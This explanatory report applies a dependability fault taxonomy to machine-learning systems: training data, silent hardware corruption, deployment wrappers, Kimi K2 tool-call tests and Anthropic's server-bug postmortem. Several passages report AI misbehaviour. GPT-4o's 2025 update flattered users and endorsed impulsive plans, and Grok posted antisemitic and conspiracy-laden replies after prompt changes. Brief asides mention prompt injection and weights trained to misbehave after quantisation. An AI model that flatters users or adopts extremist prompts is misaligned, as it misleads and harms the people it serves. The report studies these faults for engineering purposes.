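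Aviation's established rules require developers to trace software from requirements down to lines of code, which is not possible with learned weights. A joint committee of SAE International and the European body EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on aviation's own standard for machine learning, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, and its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes the document as a process standard for development and certification. Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

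The working group's page also says that AI systems, unlike other avionics software, have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". This is misleading for a network with fixed weights, which normally repeats its errors on the same picture. If certifiers treated those errors as random, they might expect a second copy of the network to catch them, but an identical copy would normally make the same errors, just as Ariane 5's backup unit failed from the same software fault as the primary unit.

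## Faults that enter through data, training code and hardware

Before a recogniser has to identify a stop sign in fog, people choose its training photographs, write its training code and buy the processors that run it. Any of these steps can introduce a fault without anyone intending harm, and the resulting weights may cause the recogniser to misread signs for years.

### From photographs to weights

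Suppose the manufacturer built its training pipeline two years ago for an earlier recogniser and accepted it after tests. It now runs the pipeline on new photographs to produce weights for a new recogniser. The pipeline is itself a system in its use phase, and its service is to deliver weights. The new recogniser is still in development, so a fault in the pipeline can be classed differently for each system.

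| Step | Typical fault | For the pipeline | For the recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The photographers work only in summer | Interaction fault | Development fault (or specification fault) |
| Labelling | Somebody labels a snowy 30 sign as 80 | Interaction fault | Development fault |
| Preparation | The code swaps the red and blue values of each pixel | Development fault | Development fault |
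| Settings | An engineer types a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times too high | Configuration fault | Development fault |
| Library | An outside supplier's code computes the training error wrongly | Development fault | Development fault |
| Computation | A worn processor multiplies wrongly | Physical fault | No class among the 31 |
| Testing | Some test pictures are also in the training set | Interaction fault | None |
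| Release | Somebody copies the weights of an older run into the car | Interaction fault | Development fault |

Avizienis and colleagues write that some development faults arise because "human-made tools are faulty". They count tools as part of the development environment, along with developers, test facilities and the physical world. The training pipeline is one of the tools used to develop the recogniser. A wrong label is an error in the pipeline's data, and the pipeline fails when it delivers weights corrupted by that label. If weights can contain a fault at all, this failure puts a dormant development fault into the recogniser.

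The last column of the table gives an engineer little help because almost every entry is "development fault". The pipeline column is more useful because its entries call for different protections. A second labeller can catch wrong labels and a code review can catch swapped colours, but neither will find a worn processor.

Test pictures that overlap with the training pictures are an exception because they don't change the weights and so add no fault to the product. They inflate the measured accuracy, which hides other faults, and the manufacturer may release a recogniser that it should have rejected.

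The pipeline's own phase matters as well. If somebody had mislabelled the snowy sign two years ago, while assembling the data with which the manufacturer built and accepted the pipeline, the label would be a development fault for the pipeline too. (A labeller who did it on purpose would have introduced a malicious fault.)

### Five categories and 92 fault types

Researchers have also classified training faults by starting with what developers report. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, examined 1,059 documents about projects that use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, the most popular frameworks for neural networks. Of these, 477 were discussions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and the rest were records of problems and code changes on GitHub, where developers share code. At least two researchers labelled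 each document with the root cause of the problem.

Only 149 documents described a fault specific to deep learning. The team then interviewed ten researchers and ten practitioners, which yielded another 226 instances. They sorted all 375 into 92 types under five headings.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The structure of the network | An unsuitable activation function |
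| Tensors and inputs | The shape, type or format of arrays of numbers | A transposed array |
| Training | Data quality, data preparation, settings, training method and testing | Wrong labels |
| GPU usage | Work on graphics processors | A reference to the wrong device |
| API | Calls to the framework | A missing call |

The documents and the interviews revealed different problems. The most frequent fault in the documents was an array of the wrong shape, with 21 instances there and five in the interviews. "Not enough training data" came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the documents. This is plausible, because programmers can ask strangers about an error message but can hardly ask them about a shortage of data. One interviewee had loaded data with the channels in the wrong position, a mismatch that, like the forgotten division by 255, did not crash the program.

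To check the result, the team surveyed 21 other developers. For 13 of the 15 categories in the questionnaire, at least half of the respondents had encountered such faults. Problems with training data were the most common, reported by 95 per cent. Of those who reported them, 61 per cent rated them critical and 78 per cent said they took a lot of effort to fix. Missing, redundant or wrong layers were the least common, at 24 per cent.

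The classification omits most of the eight viewpoints of the 2004 taxonomy. It does not distinguish slips from decisions, accidents from incompetence, or natural causes from human ones. It also leaves out bugs in the frameworks, in effect treating only the developers' own code and data as part of the system. Nearly all the faults it does include would fall into classes 1 to 4 of the 2004 taxonomy, which cover nonmalicious software faults introduced during development.

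In return, it offers more detail within those four classes. The 2004 scheme can put a wrong label and an unsuitable activation function in the same class, although fixing the first requires rechecking the photographs and fixing the second requires changing the code. But a team short of snowy pictures also needs the 2004 scheme's viewpoints, which separate deliberate faults from accidental ones. A checklist may prevent a repeat if somebody forgot about winter, but it won't help if a manager deliberately refused to pay for a winter trip.

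The taxonomy also covers only a small part of what goes wrong in such projects. Humbatova and colleagues inspected a random sample of 100 repair records before filtering and found that 97 concerned general programming rather than deep learning.

### How real the benchmark faults are

Researchers have collected faults into benchmarks for testing tools that find or repair them. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026, first published in 2024) checked five of these benchmarks by hand. Of the 490 faults listed, they excluded 185 for reasons such as dead links, duplicates and questions that did not describe a bug. They compared the other 305 with the posts and code changes they came from.

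| Condition | Faults that meet it |
|---|---|
| The faulty code matches the source | 161 (52.8%) |
| The repair matches the source | 222 (72.8%) |
| The training data match the source | 219 (71.8%) |
| The training data are realistic | 130 (42.6%) |
| All four | 47 (15.4%) |

Some departures from the original posts were large. In one post, a programmer complained that a network that predicts the toxicity of chemicals returned zero whenever the right answer was negative. The benchmark's training data for this fault was the list of right answers printed in the post, arranged in eight columns. It included none of the original data describing the chemicals.

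The figure of 15.4 per cent makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is, because almost half of the 305 faults come from a single collection about arrays of the wrong shape. These faults crash the program whether or not the data are real, so made-up data do little harm. Only one of the collection's 142 faults meets all four conditions, compared with 46 of the 163 (28 per cent) in the other four collections.

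When the researchers tried to reproduce the faults, they waived the two data conditions for that collection, which left 90 candidates. They ran each faulty and each repaired version 20 times. They counted a fault that lowered performance as reproduced only if the worst repaired run was at least as good as the best faulty run and the improvement was statistically significant. They reproduced 49 of the 90 faults, or 54 per cent, and 46 of these behaved the same way in all runs.

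These results weaken some of the evidence for debugging tools. Jahangirova and colleagues could check 38 of the faults used to test *DeepLocalize*, and only 11 met all four conditions. The tool may work just as well on faithful copies of real faults, but the test did not show that it does.

The study also defines a deep-learning fault as inadequate behaviour that occurs because a human error during development or training made the component "functionally insufficient". This definition combines the vocabulary of ISO 21448 with the 2004 idea of a human-made development fault, and it excludes inadequate behaviour caused by a worn processor.

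### Artificial faults

Because real faults are scarce, many researchers create artificial ones, called *mutants*. They can change the data or the training code and train a new network, or damage the weights or layers of a trained one. Damaging a trained network takes much less computation because it doesn't have to be retrained.

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* compared planting faults before training with planting them afterwards, using 86 real faults. For each real fault, the researchers started from the repaired program and trained five correct networks and five faulty ones. They planted faults with a different tool for each method, then recorded which test pictures exposed each fault, meaning the correct network read the picture properly and the altered one did not.

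For a test picture *t*, let M(t) be the share of the five runs in which it exposes the artificial fault, and F(t) the share in which it exposes the real one. The study uses two measures:

coupling = (sum of the smaller of M(t) and F(t)) / (sum of M(t))

similarity = (sum of the smaller of M(t) and F(t)) / (sum of the larger of M(t) and F(t))

In an example with three pictures, M is 1.0, 0.4 and 0, and F is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. Adding the smaller value for each picture gives 1.0, adding the M values gives 1.4, and adding the larger value for each picture gives 2.2. The coupling is 1.0/1.4, or about 0.71, and the similarity is 1.0/2.2, or about 0.45. Coupling is higher because the third picture, which exposes only the real fault, doesn't affect it.

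Faults planted before training had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 real faults and the highest median similarity for 64. The researchers counted ties in favour of this method, but statistical tests on the medians also supported it, with medium to large effects. The planted faults still imitated the real ones only roughly, with a typical similarity of about 0.15 to 0.25 for each kind of planted fault.

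There are two reasons for caution. The tool that plants faults before training takes its fault types from earlier studies of real faults, including the taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues, which gave it an advantage. Also, 67 of the 86 "real" faults come from three of the collections whose realism Jahangirova and colleagues question.

None of the 92 fault types in the taxonomy is a change to the weights after training, and artificial changes of that sort imitate real faults less well. This suggests looking for faults in the data and the code, where people introduce them before training spreads their effects over many weights.

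### Silent data corruption

Hardware can corrupt a model's weights even when people have made no mistakes in the data or code. In *silent data corruption*, a processor returns a wrong result with no sign of an error. Large training runs are exposed to it because they use thousands of processors for weeks. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

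Ma and colleagues obtained 15 defective computers that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. They paired each with a sound computer and trained the same language model on both. Their setup ensured that any two sound computers would produce identical results, so any difference came from the defect. To measure the error introduced in a single step, they copied the sound computer's weights to the defective one after every step, which kept earlier errors from accumulating.

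On the worst machine, almost 3 per cent of the values in one part of the calculation were wrong, while three machines showed no errors in that test. The errors came in bursts. A training step changes the weights according to a *gradient*, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change. The error in the gradient never exceeded about 5 per cent of the correct gradient's size, and on most machines it stayed below 2 per cent.

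When the researchers let the errors accumulate, the weights drifted from those of the healthy machine, although the model's average prediction error stayed similar. On some machines, *fine-tuning* (further training of a finished model) produced sudden jumps in prediction error, which in some cases ruined the weights completely.

Identifying the processor that caused a fault is hard. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors from a large training cluster. The usual artificial tests missed more than 60 per cent of defective devices, because a processor may fail only on particular data. Ageing caused some defects late in a device's life. The paper's method repeats the exact calculation that went wrong, with the same data, and it handled 40 incidents at ByteDance.

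A faulty processor in the training cluster is easy to classify as a fault in the pipeline. The cluster is a system in use, so a processor that wears out has a natural internal fault, class 12 or 13. A defect from the factory belongs to class 11, production defects. The fault in the resulting recogniser or language model is also easy to describe from each of the eight viewpoints. It arose in development, is inside the product, has a natural cause, affects software (since weights are data) and stays until somebody replaces the weights. But none of the 31 classes has this combination, because Avizienis and colleagues define natural faults as hardware faults.

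The taxonomy includes natural phenomena in the development environment, which can introduce faults into a product, but oddly, its classes allow for natural damage during development only in hardware. That made sense when an error in copying a program was easy to find by comparing the copy with the original, but newly trained weights have no correct copy to be compared with.

One could argue that the fault is still human-made, because somebody left out a check. The taxonomy partly supports this, since its human-made faults include omissions, "absence of actions when actions should be performed", and checks against silent corruption do exist. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that watches for suspicious updates and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. This worked well on models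 with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

Checking can also add little overhead. *TrainSDC* (2026) deliberately corrupted values during training. With ten corrupted values, its protection added an overhead of 1.65 per cent for a Llama model and 6.76 per cent for a Qwen model. With 100,000 corrupted values, training broke down without the protection but still converged with it. If the overhead were the same on a 54-day run, it would add about one to four days, and a company that omits the protection to save that time is making a deliberate choice.

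But by that reasoning, a cosmic ray would be a human fault whenever a shield could have stopped it. Avizienis and colleagues class the ray as a natural fault and the missing shield as a separate fault. A consistent classification would likewise treat a worn processor as a natural fault and the missing check as a human omission in the pipeline. It is also doubtful whether the missing check counts as an omission if no adequate check was known. A team that ran the standard tests did what engineers normally do, and Zheng and colleagues' figures suggest it would still have missed most defective processors.

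As detection tools improve and spread, failing to use them becomes easier to establish and harder to excuse. Meta (2025) says that one of its monitoring tools, which needs no separate test runs, outperforms testing-based methods by 41 per cent. However, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* points out that existing hardware protection, such as error-correcting memory, does not cover every part of a chip.

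One could also doubt that the altered weights are wrong. If the model predicts equally well, the worn processor has had no more effect than a change of random seed would, and there is just as good a case for saying that there is no fault. If the weights are ruined, the developers will notice and restore an earlier copy. The gap in the taxonomy matters when the damage is bad enough to cause failures in use but too slight to show up in tests. A new class for natural software faults that arise during development would fill the gap, and the 2004 paper allows for additions.

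### Retraining and user feedback

Manufacturers often change the weights after release. Suppose the recogniser's manufacturer collects pictures from cars on the road, retrains the network every month, tests it and sends out the new weights. In June somebody mislabels a batch of signs, and the July version misreads them. Because Avizienis and colleagues count maintenance as development, the July weights have a development fault, even though the cars have been in use for years.

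The rule works well here because every version has its own tests and somebody accepts it at a particular moment. It also covers neglect. If a country redesigns its signs and the manufacturer forgets to retrain the model, the omission is a human-made fault in maintenance, even though the weights have not changed.

Training on users' reactions is harder to classify, because users supply part of the training signal. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In early May, the company wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

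This can happen even if no vote is false, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 points and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from votes gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the vote reward has weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.5*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering answer scores higher when *w* exceeds 0.25.

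The fault lay in how OpenAI used the votes, so it was a development fault, introduced in maintenance. One could call the votes an interaction fault, since they came from outside during use, but users were using the buttons as intended, to vote for answers they liked. The decision to add the new reward was deliberate and nonmalicious, which suggests class 3 or 4.

The update looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery. Because the update was a separate version, OpenAI could undo the damage quickly by returning to the previous one.

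### Retrieval collections and agent memory

A system can also change in service while its weights stay the same. Suppose the car manufacturer offers drivers a chat assistant that searches a store of documents, called a *retrieval collection*, and adds the relevant passages to the language model's input before answering. Somebody then puts an outdated table of tyre pressures into the collection, and the assistant recommends the wrong pressure.

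If an editor at the manufacturer issued the table in a new edition of the manual, this is maintenance, and the table is a development fault. If the assistant found it on an outside website, the site is an information source in the use environment, and the table is an interaction fault. The table is harder to classify if it comes from a shared collection to which every garage can add documents. A mechanic who uploads it modifies the system, as an administrator would, but is also a user entering data in the ordinary way.

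The earlier distinction between changing what a system consists of and choosing a value that it leaves open doesn't clearly classify this case. The design leaves the collection open, which suggests use, but the documents can determine the answers as much as the program does. It helps to ask whether anybody reviews an upload before the assistant may rely on it. If somebody does, the collection has accepted versions, and the maintenance rule is useful. If nobody does, it is more sensible to treat the bad table as an interaction fault and the lack of review as the vulnerability.

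Faults can also enter through *agent memory*. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks in several steps, and some agents store notes for later. If the assistant misreads a message and notes that a driver's petrol car runs on diesel, it could tell the driver three weeks later to fill up with diesel.

Nobody modified the system from outside, so this was not maintenance. Avizienis and colleagues reserve that word for changes that involve an external agent, such as a repairman or a remote reloading of software. In their terms, the note is an error, an incorrect part of the system's state that has not yet led to a failure, and its cause is whatever made the model misread the message. They call a similar process *software aging*, in which development faults let errors such as corrupted data and accumulated rounding errors build up until the system slows down or fails.

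Engineers therefore have to improve the model to prevent further misreadings and also delete the old note, which a better model would not remove. If the driver had typed "diesel" by mistake, the cause would be an interaction fault, but the note and the bad advice would be the same. An investigator who finds only the stored note may call it the fault. It would then be an internal software fault from operation, which the 31 classes do not include. The wrong setting that the garage left in the recogniser is another fault of this kind.

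The maintenance rule fails when a system learns from each input immediately, because the 2004 scheme has no class for a fault that is both an interaction fault and a development fault. Suppose the recogniser adjusts its weights whenever a driver presses a "wrong sign" button, and a driver presses it by accident. The press comes from outside during use, so it is an interaction fault. But it also modifies the system during use, which counts as maintenance and therefore as development, so it is a development fault too.

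It seems better to count such a press as development only where somebody decides that the changed system is fit for use. Otherwise there would be hardly any interaction faults, since almost every input to such a system changes it a little. The accidental press is then an interaction fault, and the vulnerability is a design that lets one press change the weights without a check. The manufacturer can limit how much a single press changes the weights, or collect the presses and test a new version every month, which turns continuous learning back into scheduled retraining.

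## Faults in the software that deploys a model

A model with good weights can still give bad answers if its deployment wrapper is faulty. The wrapper prepares each input, runs the calculation and turns the output into something a person can read or a program can act on. All these steps rely on facts about how the developers trained the weights, and often nobody has written those facts down. Most of the public evidence about such faults comes from language models, which need a longer wrapper than the traffic-sign recogniser.

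### Six layers of the wrapper

Suppose a driver asks the car manufacturer's chat assistant for the right tyre pressure. The question and the answer pass through six layers of software. In the last column of the table, the system is the whole assistant.

| Layer | What it assumes about the weights | How the assumption can break | Likely fault class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input processing and tokeniser | Training used the same numbers for the same words | An update changes the numbers | Development fault |
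| System prompt and chat template | Training used the same markers between speakers | The server leaves out a marker | Development fault (interface mismatch) |
| Conversion to lower precision | Small rounding errors do not change the answers | One very large weight makes the rounding coarse | Development fault |
| Sampling and runtime | The model works well with the chosen settings | An operator enters an unsuitable setting | Configuration fault |
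| Output filter | Bad answers look as they did when developers built the filter | New weights word them differently | Development fault, introduced in maintenance |
| Tool connections | The model writes requests in the agreed format | The model leaves out part of a name | Development fault (often an interface mismatch) |

A language model works with numbers, so a *tokeniser* splits the question into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. Suppose "tyre" had the number 4,182 during training, and an update adds a new token at the top of the list, which moves every other token down by one. The model now receives 4,183 for "tyre", which was a different token's number during training, and nothing crashes. Other tokeniser faults affect only the token count. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) mentions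 a program whose token count for GPT-4o was wrong and differed from the provider's. A program that undercounts may send more text than fits into the *context window*, the amount of text a model can process at once.

The *system prompt* is text that the operator places before the conversation, such as an instruction to discuss only the car. The *chat template* joins the system prompt, the driver's question and any earlier messages into one text, with markers that show where each turn begins and ends. The model learned these markers in training, so a missing marker can change its behaviour as much as a missing instruction can.

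*Quantisation* stores the weights in a shorter format to save memory and time. Suppose a group of weights lies between −1 and 1, and the converter represents them with 255 evenly spaced values. These values are about 0.008 (2/254) apart, so a weight of 0.03 becomes about 0.031. If one weight in the group is 10, the values must cover −10 to 10, so they are about 0.08 apart and the weight of 0.03 becomes zero.

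Conversion differs from the other layers because it replaces the weights. The original weights receive no wrong input, so it makes little sense to describe the damage as an interaction fault from their side. The converted weights are a new version of the component, and they have a development fault that the original does not. If the manufacturer knew about the loss of accuracy and accepted it to save memory, the fault is deliberate, or there is no fault at all as long as the assistant still meets its requirement. (An attacker can also train weights that misbehave only after conversion.)

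The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, and the runtime draws one of them. A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. The runtime raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A second setting, *top-p*, keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it takes for their total probability to reach a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, all three tokens remain possible at T = 1, but at T = 0.5 the first two reach the threshold, so the runtime never draws the third.

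Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models, investigated reports of odd benchmark scores. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings. The company made its own programming interface (API) enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons before answering. This prevents the configuration fault for customers of that API, but anyone who runs the weights on other software can still choose the wrong settings.

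An output filter relies on recognisable features of bad answers. If the manufacturer replaces the weights, the new model may give the same dangerous advice in words that the filter does not cover. The fault is in the combination, because the filter's code is unchanged and the new weights may be better than the old ones in every test. The filter can also conflict with the runtime. Many assistants display their answers in pieces, and a filter that checks each piece separately will miss a forbidden phrase that begins in one piece and ends in the next.

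Tool connections let the model use other programs, such as a database of tyre pressures. The model writes a request, called a *tool call*, in an agreed format. A *parser* (code that takes text apart) extracts the tool's name and the search terms, and the wrapper then runs the tool. Because the model generates its requests token by token from probabilities, they sometimes differ slightly from the agreed format.

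### Kimi K2 on other people's servers

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how several of these layers failed together. vLLM is an open-source program that runs language models on servers. An engineer used it to run Kimi K2 and sent the model a standard set of 4,000 requests, many of which called for a tool. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls on this set. vLLM produced 218. The engineer found three causes:

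- The chat template had an option that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn, but it did not declare this option by name. vLLM passes on only declared options, so it silently dropped this one. The model often continued the conversation as plain text and never called a tool.
- vLLM turns an empty message into a list that contains one empty piece of text. The template could handle only plain text, so it pasted the list, brackets included, into the prompt.
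- Kimi's documentation prescribes identifiers such as "functions.search:2" for tool calls. The model sometimes wrote "search:2", and vLLM's parser, which split the identifier at the full stop, discarded the call.

The first two are clear interface mismatches. vLLM's developers had deliberately restricted the options for security, and the template worked on the software that Moonshot used. The identifiers differ because the model departed from its own documented format, which it tended to do when earlier messages contained irregular identifiers from another system. Moonshot's service renames all old identifiers before the model reads them, so its customers rarely see the problem.

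After the repairs, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the article's table, or 971 according to its text. Another 318 calls still failed the check. In some of them, the model called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from generating the name of any tool that is not in the current request. Someone who downloads the weights does not get this component, even if every file is identical to Moonshot's.

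Moonshot runs the same kind of test on companies that sell access to its models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results from 15 November 2025 for a version of Kimi K2 released that September, using two measures. *Schema accuracy* is the share of tool calls that fit the required format. *Trigger similarity* shows whether a provider's copy calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's service does. If P is the share of the provider's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's calls that the provider matched, then

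similarity = 2PR / (P + R)

The vLLM run had P = 81.96 per cent and R = 85.24 per cent, for a combined score of 83.57 per cent. Repeated runs of Moonshot's own service do not match perfectly either, because sampling is random. They scored 84 per cent on average and 82.71 per cent at worst, so Moonshot accepts any score above 80 per cent.

| Service | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity |
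|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.00% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.52% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.47% | 50.60% |

Of the 14 services that Moonshot does not run itself, five had perfect schema accuracy and six scored between about 72 and 76 per cent. Those six scores are close enough to suggest a shared cause, possibly the lack of a component like the Enforcer, since vLLM is one of the six and lacks one, and Moonshot advises all providers to add one. Every call Groq made was valid, but it called tools on different requests, which checking the format alone would not reveal.

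Moonshot compares other providers with its own competing service, so low similarity shows that a provider's results differ from Moonshot's, not that they are wrong. Schema accuracy is harder to dispute, because anyone can check whether a call fits its format, and Moonshot has published half of the test requests. In its later account, Moonshot calls the differences between providers "widespread" and describes six tests for them. One is a long mathematics test meant to reveal effects of lower precision that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Without such tests, a customer who sees only a bad answer cannot tell whether the model is weak or the server is faulty.

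### Whether a system prompt is code, configuration or input

A wrong marker is easy to classify as a software fault, but a system prompt is harder to classify because it consists of ordinary sentences. One could call it code because it determines what the product does, configuration because an operator can change it without touching the program, or input because the model reads it as text along with the user's message. A harmful instruction in the prompt would belong to a different class of fault in each case.

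| View of the prompt | Class of a harmful instruction | Protection it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Development fault | Review and testing before release |
| Configuration | Configuration fault | Limits on the permitted text and on who may change it |
| Input | Interaction fault | A model that resists bad instructions, and checks on incoming text |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the system. If the system is only the model's weights, every prompt is input. For a company that offers a model through an API, a customer's system prompt is also input. For the customer who wrote the prompt, tested an application with it and released the two together, the prompt is part of the program. The configuration view suits a text field in a finished product, such as one where each garage enters its opening hours.

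But a prompt is not typical of any of the three groups it belongs to. A model accepts any sentence, unlike a compiler, which rejects many mistakes in code. A prompt can also contain almost anything, rather than one of the few values a setting usually permits, and the effect of one instruction may depend on the others. As with retrieval collections and continuous learning, it helps to ask whether somebody accepts the changed system as fit for use. A prompt that a company reviews, tests and releases in versions is best treated as code.

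On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began to answer unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that largely lacks evidence. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's "code review process for prompt changes".

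The instruction is better classed as an operational, external and deliberate fault, because the person who added it acted more like an intruder tampering with a running system. xAI already handled prompts as code, which would make the instruction a development fault introduced during maintenance, but that case is weak because nobody accepted the changed version. It is unclear whether the fault was malicious, since xAI gave neither a name nor a motive, and an unauthorised change is not necessarily meant to do harm.

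The review process is a separate fault, a vulnerability, because an employee could bypass it. xAI promised checks to prevent unreviewed changes, a round-the-clock monitoring team and publication of Grok's prompts. The Decoder (2025) notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. If both explanations are right, the vulnerability stayed open for about three months after xAI had reason to know of it.

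According to the company statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the July incident began when xAI updated some ordinary code upstream of the bot at about 11 pm on 7 July. The update unexpectedly added a set of old, withdrawn instructions. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI removed instructions one after another to see which ones mattered and blamed three, which told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

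The faulty update is a development fault on any view of prompts. The status of the prompt matters only for the next step, in which users' extremist posts reached a bot with instructions to match their tone. For the bot, those posts were interaction faults and the revived instructions were the vulnerability, much like the exploit and the unchecked buffer. (The posts influenced Grok's tone, but an attacker can also hide commands in such text, which engineers call prompt injection.)

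Musk gave a different explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That suggests a fault in the weights more than in the update. Both explanations could be right, because a model less prone to copying its users might not have failed under the old instructions. All of this evidence comes from xAI and its owner, and VentureBeat complained that the statement in May left out the technical details.

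### Three bugs in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains in detail how three overlapping bugs made the company's Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own API or the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI.

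| Bug | Start | Models and share of traffic | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September; no share given | Change withdrawn on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share given | Change withdrawn on 4 September for Haiku and 12 September for Opus |

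**Routing error.** Some short requests went to servers set up for a context window of one million tokens. The postmortem does not explain why answers were worse there. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more short requests to these servers, and the share peaked at 16 per cent two days later. The share was lower on other platforms, at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004 per cent on Vertex AI.

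About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This can happen even if only a small share of requests is misrouted. If each request independently has a 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 requests has a 1 − 0.992⁴⁵, or about 30 per cent, chance of being affected. The actual requests were not independent, because the router tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as before. This concentrated the bad answers among fewer people, who were much more severely affected.

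**Output corruption.** A misconfiguration on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit. A few people who asked questions in English got answers with a Thai greeting in the middle, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

**Compiler bug.** In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. The cause was a conflict between number formats. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, could switch some operations to 32 bits to save time.

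A simplified example shows how this can remove the most probable token. Near 0.4, the 16-bit format has steps of about 0.002, so a probability of 0.4012 is rounded to 0.4004. Suppose one operation finds the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.4012, and another keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high. The most probable token has a 16-bit probability of 0.4004, so it is removed.

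Anthropic first added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code to remove the conflict and deleted the workaround, which seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the software used an approximate method that should make mistakes only among the least probable ones. A bug in the compiler sometimes made the method return completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chip processed together and the model's configuration. This was an extreme case of an elusive fault, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on the debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed.

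### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and releases changes to a small group first. It admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and a hypothetical example shows how noise can hide such bugs. Suppose an evaluation has 500 questions and the sound model answers 80 per cent correctly. Chance gives the score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server and all of those answers are wrong, the score falls by 0.64 points. If 16 per cent go to the wrong server and it spoils one answer in ten, the score falls by about 1.3 points, which is still less than one standard deviation.

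Claude often recovers from a single mistake, which is good for users but makes a faulty server look healthy. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed random. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters and planned to run its evaluations continuously on the servers customers use, because an evaluation that bypasses the router cannot detect a routing error.

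### The same bugs from three boundaries

| Bug | System: the weights | System: the hosted service | System: a customer's application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Interaction fault | Development fault, introduced in maintenance | Interaction fault |
| Output corruption | Interaction fault | Configuration fault | Interaction fault |
| Compiler bug | Interaction fault | Development fault | Interaction fault |

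A sampling bug can be called an interaction fault for the weights because a language model takes each sampled token as input. Sampling happens after the model has computed the probabilities for one token but before it computes those for the next. If the runtime picks a Thai word by mistake, the model therefore receives that word as input.

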